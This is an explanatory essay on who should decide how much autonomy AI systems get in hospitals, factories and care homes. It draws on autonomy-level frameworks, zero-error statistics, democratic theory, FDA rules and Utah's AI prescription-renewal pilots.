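# Who should set acceptable autonomy levels for AI in hospitals, factories and care homes

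## Autonomy levels and the people who live with them

An AI system's autonomy level is how much it may do in a given task before a person must act, approve or be told. Hospitals, factories and care homes set these levels for places shared by many people, most of whom did not choose the system. No single body decides all the levels. Regulators decide some of them, managers and purchasing committees decide more, and in some workplaces elected employee representatives can delay or block a system.

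In hospitals, software that listens to consultations and writes the notes has begun to draft orders too. Pennic (2025) reported in *Abridge's AI Assistant Expands to Inpatient Notes and Orders in Epic* that one such assistant had become available on wards through Epic, an electronic record system. Oracle markets a similar tool as a way to reduce the clerical work that keeps clinicians from patients. According to *Oracle Health expands clinical AI agent* in Becker's Hospital Review, the tool covers orders for laboratory tests, imaging, prescriptions, follow-up appointments and referrals. The software drafts each order from the conversation, and a physician reviews and approves it.

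BMW is testing AEON, a wheeled humanoid robot made by Hexagon, at its car plant in Leipzig. BMW Group describes five stages: a paper assessment, laboratory tests on real production tasks, a first trial in the plant in December 2025, a second planned from April 2026, and then a pilot in battery assembly and component manufacturing. The pilot began in June, according to *BMW erprobt humanoide Roboter in Produktion* (2026), a report by the news agency dpa-AFX. In *New milestone with BMW Group*, Hexagon lists greater autonomy as an aim of the next phase and says it expects the battery work to move from a separate "Innovation Garage" into the factory itself. The robot may therefore become more autonomous at about the time it starts working near factory staff.

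Six care homes in Dorset, in the south of England, planned to install 184 bedside monitors in early 2025. According to the Local Government Association's *Dorset Council* case study, each device has a microphone and an infrared sensor, and spends two weeks learning a resident's usual night-time pattern. It then alerts staff through an app when it detects certain sounds or movements, or when the pattern changes, so staff have less reason to enter the room between alerts.

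### Permission and capability

Autonomy levels describe permission, which is what an institution allows a system to do in a stated task, place and period. Permission is separate from capability, which is what the system can do whether or not anyone allows it. People often talk as if a more capable machine were automatically more autonomous.

An AI system's capability and its permission to act can differ widely. EMJ's *EHR-integrated AI agent boosts clinical decisions* describes MIRA, a system that orders and interprets tests and draws up treatment plans by itself. It diagnosed more accurately than physicians in simulated evaluations built on real patient cases. MIRA works in a sandbox, a sealed-off record system, while a physician using Oracle's tool still approves a routine blood test. Connecting MIRA to a live ward would change its permission without changing its capability.

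MIRA is an AI agent: it pursues a goal through many steps, using tools and taking actions, with little or no instruction in between. (Usage varies. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, found no standard definition.) For such systems Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, argue that autonomy is a design decision. Developers can make a very capable agent stop and ask before every step, and can let a weak one run unattended on a small, well-defined job. Their scale has five levels, and each takes its name from the role left to the user:

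1. Operator. The user plans and drives the work. The agent helps when called, and anything it suggests waits for the user's go-ahead.
2. Collaborator. User and agent plan together and work in parallel, and the user can edit the agent's work or take it over at any point.
3. Consultant. The agent plans and does most of the work, and asks the user for expertise and preferences. The user can request changes but may have no way to take the controls.
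4. Approver. The agent turns to the user only when it is stuck or is about to do something consequential. The user can specify beforehand which actions need a sign-off.
5. Observer. The agent does everything. The user can read its activity logs and press an emergency off-switch.

In the ordinary sense, an approver is anyone who must agree before a system's proposed action takes effect, so the physician who signs drafted orders is one. On this scale, though, her software is closer to level 1, because it does nothing until she agrees. A level 4 agent would place the routine orders itself and bring her the risky ones. "A doctor approves it" therefore doesn't identify the level unless we also know which actions need approval and who drew up that list. Feng and colleagues also worry that level 4 users will lose interest and sign without looking, but they pose this as an open design question and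 do not measure it. An observer, again in the ordinary sense, watches a system act and can stop it, but does not have to agree to each action.

*Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026), which adapts the five levels for regulated settings, treats reversibility separately, as a property of the action regardless of who authorised it. For example, a nurse can cancel a duplicate blood test before anyone draws the blood, but she can't take back an injection, no matter how senior the doctor who approved it.

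For places that people share, the larger gap in the five-role scale is who counts as a "user". Feng and colleagues define the user as whoever issues the initial request, which may be a person or another AI system. The physician is a user of the order-drafting software, but the patient whose medicines it lists is not. Neither is the worker at the station next to the robot or the resident asleep beside the monitor. The scale describes the physician's position in detail but does not describe the positions of these other people.

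### What the organisation will answer for

*Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, July 2026) assigns the decision about autonomy to the institution that runs the system rather than the developer. Zheng, Dong and colleagues wrote the framework for their employer, the oil company ExxonMobil. Reviewers first rate a system's capability from C1 to C5, which limits how much autonomy they may grant it. They then choose an "allowed autonomy level", from A1 to A5, by weighing the possible harm, whether people can reverse the system's actions, and who would answer for a failure. If the risk is unacceptable even at A1, the system goes back for redesign.

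At A1, a person calls on the system for each small task. At A2, it gives advice, and people take any action that follows. At A3, it carries out whole workflows under supervision, and its actions must be approved, reversible or otherwise safeguarded. At A4, people set the goals and limits but no longer approve individual steps, and at A5 they set only policy. When an organisation chooses a level, it should never let an agent operate above the level of accountability it is prepared to accept.

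ExxonMobil runs two systems one level below what they could do. One finds and repairs gaps in drilling data. Its capability is rated C4, but it runs at A3 because an unsupervised repair can corrupt the data downstream. The other helps engineers who face about 20,000 unstructured field reports a year. It could act at A3, but the company keeps it at A2, where it only advises, because nobody can undo a wrong choice of equipment size once the part is down the well. Managers can raise or lower either setting without reassessing the system's capability. Zheng and colleagues count the two cases as evidence that the framework works, but that claim goes too far because they report no outcomes. The cases show that a company can apply the method, but it remains unknown whether the lower settings prevented any harm.

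Separating what a system can do from what it is allowed to do is sound, and more useful to a hospital than a scale that combines the two. *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (2026), for instance, proposes three levels for medical agents: assisted, cooperative and fully autonomous. It reports that no current system fully achieves the third, and so treats that level partly as a technical milestone. Such a milestone is little help to a hospital board that needs to know how much autonomy it may allow.

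But the accountability rule also overlooks the people exposed to the risk. ExxonMobil uses its own questionnaires to decide whether a risk is acceptable. In a care home, an organisation can accept legal and financial responsibility for a missed alert, but the resident who has fallen bears the physical harm, and the framework has no step for asking residents whether they accept that risk.

### One machine, several levels

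A single number also leaves out much about the machine. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) made this point long before AI agents. It divides automation into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and carrying it out. Each can be anywhere between fully manual and fully automatic. The Dorset monitor rates high on the first two functions and lower on the others.

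| Function | What the monitor does | What people do | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | Picks up sound and movement in the bedroom at night | Agree to the device beforehand; can switch it off | High |
| Analysing it | Learns the resident's usual night and compares each new one with it | Nothing from hour to hour | High |
| Deciding | Selects which events become alerts | Listen to the alert and decide whether to go | Shared |
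| Acting | Sends the alert | Walk to the room and help | Low |

The third row matters most. Staff judge only the alerts that reach them, so nobody reviews the sounds that don't trigger one. Ally Cares, the supplier, says there are usually four alerts an hour, one of which leads to a visit. Carers used to look in several times a night, whatever the room sounded like. Two thirds of the Dorset homes cut their scheduled night checks after installation, according to BCP Council's *Acoustic monitoring in care homes pilot shows reduction* (2026). In those homes, often nobody comes now unless the monitor sends an alert, so describing the system as one that "only sends alerts" leaves out an important effect.

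The monitor can still be worth using, because night checks do harm too. In *Sleep in Residential Aged Care*, an analysis of evidence to an Australian royal commission, one resident describes being unable to get to sleep after staff come in at 11pm. BCP Council reports that total falls in the six Dorset homes dropped by 49.2% and unwitnessed bedroom falls by 58.2%. NHS England had earlier reported 55% fewer night-time falls and 75% fewer unnecessary checks in three homes that used the same company's device. These are large improvements, but both pilots compared homes with their own past and had no comparison group. Ally Cares' *Dorset ICB Case Study* adds that the homes had differed in how they defined and recorded falls, and that total falls rose in one of the six. The figures are a reason to keep using the monitors, but they give much less guidance on how many rounds a home can safely drop,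 which is the part of the permission that the homes changed.

### Who is exposed, and who can leave

On a ward, the patient bears the consequences of a wrong order, and the nurses and pharmacists who act on it carry some of the risk and possibly some of the blame. In a factory, the people exposed are those who work within the robot's reach or whose pace depends on it. In a care home, they include the resident, anyone who shares the room, and the night staff. NHS England found that the device had trouble telling partners in one bedroom apart, which the developers treated as a technical fault and fixed. In a shared room, one person's agreement can also put a microphone beside someone else. Managers can monitor staff too, using an Ally Cares dashboard that shows how quickly each alert gets a response.

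Leaving is easiest for a patient at a booked appointment, who can object to the software or look for another clinic. Someone admitted in an emergency has no such choice. A factory worker can resign but loses the wages. A care-home resident would have to move house, often in poor health, and many residents cannot weigh the question at all. *A One-Year Study Using Digital Biomarkers From Sensing Technologies* reports that more than two thirds of nursing-home residents in Norway live with dementia. The Dorset homes had to explain the monitor, obtain informed consent and let residents withdraw consent by switching the sensor off. This gives a resident who understands what the device is for a real way to opt out, but opting out is worth less if the home has already cut the rounds that the sensor replaced.

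### The possible deciders and their rights

Several parties could set the level. Managers decide whatever nobody else has the power to decide, including how many people work alongside the machine on each shift. A procurement committee chooses what an institution buys and on what terms, and in hospitals it is often joined to an AI governance committee. Trade unions bargain for their members, sometimes with many employers at once. Employees of a single workplace can also elect a works council, which is separate from a union and has legal rights in dealing with the employer. Patients can speak for their own care and, through advocates, for the care of others. Residents can do the same for the place they live in, with relatives or legal representatives speaking for those who cannot. Regulators set limits before any institution chooses. Developers also have a say because they build the settings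 everyone else chooses from. Feng and colleagues propose that third parties certify a maximum level for each agent.

In practice, these parties differ in the kind of right they hold. A party with an information right must be told about a system but has no power over the decision. A party with a consultation right must be heard before the decision, but the decider may overrule it. A party with a consent right, also called a veto or co-determination, can block a decision until the parties agree or an arbiter rules.

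An institution can offer plenty of the weakest of these and still make the whole decision itself. At BMW's plant in Spartanburg, in the United States, a humanoid robot moved more than 90,000 metal parts during a ten-month trial in 2025. BMW Group involved its IT, occupational safety, process management and logistics teams early, and credits the project team's "early communication" with winning acceptance among employees. Early notice is useful, but it gives an employee who objects no right to change the plan. Participatory technology assessment goes further by having lay people study a technology and advise those who decide, but it usually stops at consultation.

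Consent is stronger, but it covers only the decision a person is asked about. In Dorset, the council's team led the procurement, a governance group drew up the criteria for scoring suppliers, and the homes volunteered to take part. Residents were consulted at the end, when each could refuse the sensor in their own room. The Local Government Association describes no role for them in choosing the supplier or deciding what should trigger an alert, and one resident's refusal does not restore the night rounds along the corridor.

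## Why tests cannot set the level alone, and who has a claim to set it

One way to avoid arguing over a system's autonomy level would be to test the system and let the results decide. An invented example shows how far that gets. A hospital has software that drafts renewals of repeat prescriptions, and a pharmacist spends two minutes checking and approving each one. After 600 supervised renewals the pharmacists have found no serious error, so the managers propose to let the software renew prescriptions by itself. The hospital handles 20,000 renewals a year. (Real pilots of automated renewal exist, but this hospital and its figures are made up.)

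### What 600 clean renewals show

Software with a clean record can still have an error rate above zero. Suppose it makes a serious error in a fraction p of renewals, each independent of the others. The chance of n renewals in a row without an error is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance falls as p rises, and the value of p at which it reaches 5% is the upper 95% limit on the error rate. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this "rule of three" to surgeons reporting complication rates of zero. It works for series of more than about 30 cases.

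For the hospital, the limit is 3/600, or 0.5%. At 20,000 renewals a year, the test result is compatible with up to 100 serious errors a year, though it doesn't show that so many are likely. If the true rate were one in 10,000, or two serious errors a year, a test of 600 renewals would find no serious errors about 94% of the time.

More testing lowers the limit, at a price:

| Renewals with no serious error | Upper 95% limit | Serious errors a year not ruled out | Pharmacist time spent checking them |
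|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 0.5% | 100 | 20 hours |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 20 | 100 hours |
| 60,000 | 0.005% | 1 | 2,000 hours |

The hospital would need three years to collect the 60,000 cases in the last row, and the supplier would probably have changed the software by then. All three limits also assume that the later renewals resemble the tested ones. If only 60 of the first 600 renewals were for patients with kidney disease, the limit for that group is 3/60, or 5%, ten times the overall limit.

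A hospital can also be too cautious with these numbers. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that upper limits chosen for safety can backfire when people use them in later decisions, and recommends using all the available information instead. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* cautions especially against using such limits in comparisons, because the pessimism compounds when people combine them. If the managers compare the software's worst plausible error rate with the pharmacists' average one, the software will look worse than the evidence warrants.

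Even a perfect estimate would leave the hospital with a choice. Checking every renewal takes about 667 staff hours a year, more than a third of a full-time job. If pharmacists catch every serious error, each catch takes less than seven hours when the software makes 100 such errors a year, and more than 330 when it makes two. People also miss errors, which raises the hours per catch. The test can narrow down which case applies, but somebody still has to decide how many hours a prevented error is worth, when pharmacists could spend those hours with patients.

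### No agreed number to borrow

Some industries have official limits on risk. In British nuclear power, according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant per year is unacceptable, and a risk below one in a million is broadly acceptable. People have to use judgement in the hundredfold range between those limits. Developers of the most advanced AI models mostly rely instead on capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that trigger extra safeguards. Such a threshold is only a proxy for risk, and the hospital could learn very little from it about its prescriptions.

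*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) likewise finds no widely agreed criteria for when an AI risk becomes intolerable. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) says that no major jurisdiction has set an acceptable failure rate for high-risk AI. It argues that neither engineers nor self-certifying companies can legitimately choose that rate. It calls for public deliberation, after which standards bodies would turn the agreed rates into technical requirements. It adds that for uses such as emergency triage, there is no existing consensus or long accident record to draw on.

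In the meantime, whoever runs the system sets the number. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) advises each organisation to identify the highest risk it will tolerate, and to involve outside groups such as community organisations when it assesses impacts. In the terms used for rights, involving these groups in this way counts as consultation at most.

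A public limit would improve on this, but it would be an average. The hospital could meet a limit of 0.1% whether its 20 errors were scattered at random among patients or all affected people with kidney disease. *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance* (2025) treats two questions as central to risk regulation: who decides which risks are acceptable, and whom those risks concern. In the example, the hospital gains 667 hours, while the errors fall on patients. Several parties can claim the authority to make that trade, on different grounds.

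### Exposure to harm

Patients can claim a say because an error would hurt them. Political theorists generalize this claim as the all-affected principle, which holds that anyone affected by a decision should be able to influence it. Fung and Gray, in *The All-Affected Principle*, trace the idea to the law code of the Roman emperor Justinian and the modern wording to the political scientist Robert Dahl. Dahl thought it was very likely the best general principle of inclusion anyone would find, but he also listed its awkward consequences. The principle appeals because, as Warren (2017) puts it in *The All Affected Interests Principle*, people without a say are likely to be at the mercy of forces over which they have little or no control.

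Listing the affected people is difficult. Goodin (2007), in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives*, points out that "everyone actually affected" is circular, because who is affected depends on what the deciders choose. Dropping the pharmacist's check affects the patients who receive a wrong prescription, while keeping it affects those who wait longer to see a pharmacist, so nobody could list the eligible voters until after the vote. "Everyone possibly affected" avoids this circularity, but Goodin accepts that it would give virtually everyone a vote on virtually everything. Since that is impossible, he falls back on compensation for people harmed by decisions in which they had no part.

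A hospital can manage with more modest forms of influence. Fung and Gray describe several that stop short of a vote, such as a right to speak, representation through a union, or a duty on the deciders to review how their choice affects other people. They also suggest that influence could grow with a person's stake, much as a parent-teacher association admits a school's parents but not the rest of the neighbourhood. Angell and Huseby's *The All Affected Principle* compares several ways of weighting votes. In one, a person's weight rises with her stake in each decision. In another, everyone has the same total voting power and divides it among decisions as they choose, so a patient with twelve repeat prescriptions could use nearly all of hers on the renewal software and leave little for other decisions.

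Neither scheme would do much to protect a small group at unusual risk. Anna Stilz, whose criticisms Fung and Gray set out, objects that a minority with a vote may still be too small to protect itself. The kidney patients account for a tenth of the test cases, and people for whom the software is quick and safe could easily outvote them. A protection that doesn't depend on winning a vote would serve them better, such as a guaranteed pharmacist's check on any drug that the kidneys clear.

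Fung and Gray report Thomas Christiano's point that the party with the most at stake typically has the least bargaining power, because having a lot at stake often means having poor alternatives. A care-home resident with nowhere else to go is in this position. Exposure to harm therefore gives patients and residents a very strong claim to be heard and to have certain protections fixed in advance, but it is a much weaker basis for deciding who votes.

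### Knowledge of the work and of the machine

Staff have a claim to set the level because they know how the work goes wrong. A pharmacist may know that one clinic sends its dose changes a week late, so a renewal that looks correct on the screen repeats the old dose. Workers without advanced training can have this kind of knowledge too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Economic Democracy* cites research on French garbage collectors whose joint deliberation made their work more efficient.

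Critics of workplace democracy object that employees lack the expertise to run an organisation. González-Ricoy (2014), in *Firms, States, and Democracy*, answers with the parallel-case argument, which holds that whatever justifies democracy in a state also justifies it at work. Citizens don't have to show that they could run a finance ministry before they vote, so it would be odd to demand the equivalent from pharmacists. This argument supports giving employees a general share in governing, but it is less convincing for narrow technical questions, such as whether 600 renewals were a representative sample, where a majority can be wrong.

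Individual employees rarely have the technical knowledge or bargaining power to challenge a complex system alone, as *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) observes, so in practice a union or an elected body usually speaks for them. Unions also defend jobs, and a union might fight to keep the 667 hours of paid checking even if the checks caught nothing. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that unions have often excluded workers by gender, race or migration status, so a union's claim to speak for all employees also needs testing. Managers have the opposite interest, because the same 667 hours are a cost in their budget. These interests don't make either side's argument false, but they are a reason to ask both for evidence, starting with a log of what the pharmacists have corrected.

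*Reclaiming Constitutional Authority of Algorithmic Power* (2025) argues that unions represent the people when they negotiate the terms on which employers use AI, and that government agencies should not override the result. This is plausible where the negotiating parties bear most of the risk. In 2023, for example, Hollywood's screenwriters won a contract under which companies cannot require them to use AI, and that rule mainly affects writers and studios. But a hospital's managers and its union could agree to drop the prescription check in return for a pay rise, and the patients, who elected neither side, would bear the risk. An agency that blocked the deal would be protecting those patients.

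Engineers and clinical safety specialists know things about the software that the pharmacists don't, such as which kinds of input confuse it and whether an update has made the old test results worthless, so nobody else can reliably judge the test. They also have more influence than it appears, because they usually define what counts as a "serious error". A clean record is fairly easy to achieve if only errors that put someone in hospital count, but harder if a week without antidepressants counts too. *Making the invisible visible* (Lucivero, Delvenne and van Oudheusden, 2019) describes a similar pattern in technology assessment, where organisers ask lay people about values but do not invite them to criticise how experts select and present the facts. It also reports that developers tend to play down public concerns that are hard to quantify.

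Patients and front-line staff should therefore help decide what counts as a serious error before the test begins. The experts still need some power of their own, because a popular vote to accept the software would not lower a limit from 0.5% to 0.1%. They should be able to block a proposed level by finding that the evidence does not support it.

### Ownership and the right to manage

Managers normally decide by default, and the simplest defence of this is that the organisation owns the equipment. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives two replies. First, shareholders do not own a modern corporation in the way a family owns a shop, since the corporation is a separate legal entity in which they hold certain rights. Second, even outright ownership of a thing does not bring authority over people. In the philosopher Christopher McMahon's example, someone who lends a car to friends does not gain full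 authority over everything they do. Similarly, owning a robot entitles a company to switch it off or sell it, but it is far from obvious that ownership also entitles the company to decide how close the robot may come to somebody's head.

Efficiency is a better argument. The economist Ronald Coase explained firms as a way to avoid renegotiating a contract every time something changes. No employment contract can cover everything, so managers keep residual authority, the power to decide whatever the contract leaves open. When the prescription software fails on a night with two pharmacists off sick, someone has to redirect staff immediately, and a committee would be too slow. González-Ricoy (2021), in *Little Republics*, accepts all of this but denies that residual authority has to go unchecked.

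Much of the recent debate about such checks responds to the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson, who describes companies as "private governments". She argues that employers, especially in the United States, hold vast authority over employees they can usually dismiss without giving a reason. Hélène Landemore and Isabelle Ferreras have defended the comparison between firms and states against its main objections. González-Ricoy examines in detail four supposed differences between the two: states can use physical force, they are hard to leave, their authority covers more of people's lives, and that authority is final.

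The second difference matters most for shared places. The economist Tyler Cowen and others hold that a flexible labour market protects employees because they can take another job. González-Ricoy replies that moving to another town is much easier than emigrating, yet few people think this makes checks on a mayor unnecessary. An employer's authority is continuous, like a mayor's, and leaving a job is expensive for anyone who lives on a wage.

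This argument fits care-home residents even better than employees. Residents find it harder to leave, and the home has authority over them day and night, including over when the lights go out and who enters their bedrooms. But most of the literature on workplace democracy is about workers, and giving every member of staff a vote on a care home's night monitors would not give residents any more power.

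Economists have long predicted that giving workers power would be costly. Michael Jensen and William Meckling expected employees with seats on company boards to convert the firm's assets to their own use. The evidence reviewed in the Stanford Encyclopedia does not support this. German companies with worker representatives on their boards differ only modestly from those without, and in Norway the benefits to workers in such companies depend mainly on firm size and unionisation. The fear therefore looks exaggerated, as does the hope that a few board seats will change much. But these studies concern companies in general, and a local veto might have more effect on a question as narrow as an AI system's autonomy level.

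### Legal responsibility and democratic authority

The hospital, and perhaps the pharmacist whose name is on the prescription, will be held liable for a serious error. Liability is a good reason to give them power over the level, because it gives them an incentive to prevent such errors. But that incentive depends on what can be proved in court. A patient who takes the wrong dose may be able to sue, while one who waits three extra weeks because the pharmacists were busy checking safe renewals almost certainly can't. A hospital that thinks mainly about lawsuits may therefore keep the check for too long, and a care home whose residents seldom sue may drop its night rounds too soon. Compensation, Goodin's fallback, also arrives late, and a frail resident may die before receiving it.

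Responsibility does support a narrower power, which is to refuse to answer for a system at a level of autonomy one thinks unsafe. A pharmacist who could lose her licence, for example, should be able to refuse to put her name to prescription renewals she has not read. Her right to refuse does not settle whether the hospital may issue them in some other way.

Elected lawmakers, and the regulators who act under their laws, can claim to represent everyone, including the patients in the queue. *The Right to AI* (2025) argues, partly on grounds of democratic legitimacy, that citizens should be able to deliberate on the aims of AI systems and on how people can seek redress, because these systems shape access to things such as loans and university places. McMahon leaves much less room for local participation, because he holds that the moral case for democracy applies categorically only at the level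 of final political authority. On his view, employees have already had their say as voters if a democratic state decides that they should have little control over their firms.

González-Ricoy answers that an office is not democratic just because it has a democratic origin. A majority could vote to appoint an all-powerful president for life, who would still be unaccountable. Similarly, a law that leaves autonomy levels to hospital managers may be legitimate, but it gives patients and staff no way to challenge the managers' decisions.

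The other weakness of national rules is that lawmakers are far from the workplaces they regulate. A rule has to suit both a teaching hospital and a home with twelve beds, and lawmakers cannot know how many pharmacists are on duty on a Sunday night. There is also a limit to how much should be put to a public vote. *Democratically Binding* (Goodin 2011) argues that an ideal democracy could extend the vote to an unlimited range of people but should still restrict what they vote on. Lawmakers are well placed to settle which harms no hospital may risk, but badly placed to run its pharmacy.

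### One decider or divided powers

Each claim above supports a different kind of power, and an institution can give those powers to different parties. One party sets a ceiling, the highest autonomy level anyone may choose. Another can veto particular changes. A third chooses freely within those limits. Dividing the powers this way is slower than having a single decider, and it makes blame harder to assign.

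In the prescription example, a regulator might set the ceiling by allowing renewals without approval only for a list of lower-risk drugs. It could also require 3,000 clean test cases, at least 600 of them from patients with kidney disease, which would lower the limit for that group from 5% to 0.5%. Representatives of patients and staff would agree the definition of a serious error and could veto the removal of the pharmacist's check. Managers would decide everything else, including whether to use the software at all. If something went wrong, they could restore the check immediately without asking anyone.

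The veto is the risky part of this arrangement because it may harm people who are not represented. If the representatives block the change for a year, the pharmacists spend another 667 hours checking renewals. The hospital could have used that time for about 2,000 twenty-minute consultations. The patients who miss them have no say in the decision and may never learn that there was a choice. The veto may still be justified, since the pharmacists' checks may prevent dozens of injuries, but those who use it should have to give reasons and should not be able to block a change indefinitely.

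Designers of company constitutions have faced the same problem. Ferreras, in *Democratizing the Corporation*, regards workers as "labor investors" with a legitimate right to help govern the firm, and has proposed one chamber for shareholders and another for workers. Both would have to agree on important matters. *Workplace Democracy, the Bicameral Firm, and Stakeholder Theory* identifies gridlock as a risk of this design. A third chamber for patients or residents would presumably increase that risk, which is a reason to limit their veto to a short list of subjects.

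The Stanford Encyclopedia describes two ways of breaking deadlocks on German company boards. In coal, iron and steel companies, shareholders and workers have equal votes on the supervisory board, and a neutral arbiter steps in when they cannot agree. In other companies with formally equal boards, the chair, who always comes from the shareholders' side, has the casting vote. An arbiter gives both sides a reason to make arguments that would persuade an outsider, whereas shareholders with the casting vote can win without persuading the workers. A hospital that offers its staff and patients "equal representation" on an AI committee should have to say which of these methods it would use to break a tie.

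It also matters who decides what comes to a vote. Fung and Gray note that agendas fix the options before a decision is made, and a party with a veto can block only what someone proposes. The night rounds in Dorset lay outside the residents' veto. The hospital's managers could likewise keep staffing outside the representatives' veto by asking them to approve the software in the spring and then cutting two pharmacist posts in the autumn. To prevent this, the written permission for the software would have to state the staffing that goes with it, so that a later cut would count as a change to the permission and the representatives could veto it.

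## What regulators settle before an institution chooses

In the prescription example, a regulator set the ceiling on autonomy by listing the drugs that software could renew without a pharmacist's approval. Few real rules are that direct. Regulators more often limit autonomy by controlling the uses for which a maker may sell a product, or by requiring that someone can stop it. Some rules also set a minimum for what people must still do themselves, which an institution can raise but not lower.

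### Intended use in hospitals

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorises medical devices, including software, for an "intended use", which specifies what the product does, which patients it is for and who may use it. It can determine whether a clinician must review the output. In 2018 the FDA authorised two image-reading systems with different review requirements. IDx-DR checks photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease, and staff at a family doctor's practice can act on its result without an eye specialist reviewing them. ContaCT searches brain scans for signs of a stroke and alerts a specialist, but clinicians still have to read the scans and make the diagnosis.

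The maker of IDx-DR tested it on 900 patients at ten primary-care sites to obtain permission for the more autonomous use. The system identified 87.4% of those with more than mild disease, so it missed about one in eight. The FDA accepted this for a screening test. It estimated at the time that half of people with diabetes did not see an eye doctor every year, so for many patients the alternative to the software was no examination.

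A hospital can be stricter than the intended use, for example by having a specialist check every negative result. It also has some freedom to be less strict, because the FDA regulates products and leaves the practice of medicine largely to the states. The intended use restricts the maker more than the hospital, since a doctor may use a device in a way its maker never tested, but the maker may not promote that use.

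### Decision software that escapes device law

In 2016 Congress took some software that advises clinicians out of the legal definition of a device. The agency explains how it reads that law in the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), a final but non-binding guidance document. Software escapes device law only if it meets all four conditions, which the consultancy Innolitics transcribes in *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026):

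1. It does not process medical images, signals from laboratory tests, or patterns from sensors such as a heart trace.
2. It displays or analyses ordinary medical information, such as patient records and clinical guidelines.
3. It supports a health professional's decision. Software that advises patients or their carers directly is a device.
4. It lets the professional review the basis for each recommendation, so that she does not rely mainly on the software.

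The fourth condition requires the developer to make review possible, but it does not require anyone to review anything, so it does not set a minimum level of human control. The FDA does recognise automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when one's own judgement or other evidence should have led one to reject it, and expects it to grow under time pressure. Software for urgent decisions therefore cannot meet the condition. A program that estimates a patient's future risk of heart trouble can avoid FDA enforcement, but it remains a regulated device if it predicts an event within 24 hours.

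The 2026 text relaxed one rule that directly affects autonomy. Under the 2022 version, software that gave a single answer instead of a list of options was a device, according to FDA Law Blog's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*. The FDA now intends not to enforce device requirements when only one option is "clinically appropriate" and the software meets the other conditions. For example, a program may suggest one antibiotic to a doctor based on the patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics. The law firm Covington points out in *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) that the agency does not define how developers should decide when a single option is appropriate.

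In practice, developers will make that judgement first. The relaxed rule applies where a careless approval is easiest, because a doctor given one option can click "accept" without having to choose among several. A hospital that buys such software may be getting a product no regulator has tested, and it will have to decide for itself how doctors review the recommendations.

### Utah's staged permission

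Utah has gone further by suspending some of its own rules. A 2024 state law lets its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy waive specific requirements for a limited time so that companies can test AI. The office's first agreement on prescriptions was with Doctronic, a company whose software questions patients and renews their existing medicines. The terms appear in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025 despite its title. It comes closer than any other rule described here to a regulator choosing an autonomy level, and it plans to raise that level in steps:

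| Phase | Patients | What physicians review |
|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| Two | Next 1,000 | Every renewal, afterwards |
| Three | All later patients | A monthly sample of 5–10% |

The physician approves renewals in phase one. In phase two she might not find a mistake until after the patient has started taking the pills, and in phase three at least nine renewals in ten can go through without her. In every phase, the software may renew only the 192 medicines on an agreed list, which excludes controlled substances. It may not start a medicine or change a treatment plan, and it must refer complicated cases to a physician. Patients must consent and can ask for a human review at any point, and pharmacists can send any renewal back to a doctor.

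The rule of three shows roughly how much the early phases can establish. If physicians found no serious error among 250 patients, with one renewal each, the upper 95% limit on the error rate would be 3/250, or 1.2%. If they still found none after all 1,250 patients, it would be 0.24%. But the list runs from vitamin D to apixaban and rivaroxaban, blood thinners that can cause dangerous bleeding, and 1,250 patients are fewer than seven per medicine on average. A record with no serious errors could therefore consist mostly of easy cases. The agreement also names measures to report, such as how often physicians agree with the software, but doesn't set the rate of agreement required before the next phase.

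Under these terms, the state agreed not to take licensing action against a provider merely for being the named prescriber on the software's renewals, provided that she relies on the software and does not deal directly with the patient or another provider. Patients can still sue, but physicians now have less reason to refuse to sign prescriptions they have not read.

In a letter of 20 April 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) objected that it had learned of the agreement only afterwards. Eleven of its 14 members signed the letter, which called for an immediate suspension. State officials declined the next day in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). They wrote that the pilot was already operating safely because physicians were still approving every renewal, and that the board's role was advisory. They invited its members to review the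 pilot's data and comment on future proposals. Their response was a reasonable defence of phase one, but it did much less to answer the objection to software renewing prescriptions without a doctor's prior approval, which the later phases allow.

Early results were reassuring but limited. About three months after the launch, the office reported in *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* that it knew of no serious safety incidents. Doctronic had rated disagreements between physicians and the software as "minor-to-moderate" risk at worst. An outside team that tried to misuse the system found potential vulnerabilities, and the office had no robust evidence of benefits yet. According to ACDIS's *Clinicians mostly agreed with AI prescribing pilot's renewal recommendations*, physicians usually reached the same decision as the software. All of these results come from renewals that a physician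 approved first, so they are little evidence of what happens without that approval.

By October, Utah had again raised the level of autonomy it allows. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) reported that software from Nolla Health may write first prescriptions for acne, with three stages of physician review. In April, officials had defended the Doctronic pilot partly by saying that its software could not start a prescription. *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health* (Vaidya, 2026) described three new pilots that could eventually provide care plans and medicines without human review. The state's partners now include two large hospital groups, University of Utah Health and Intermountain Health, according to *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (Utah News Dispatch, 2026).

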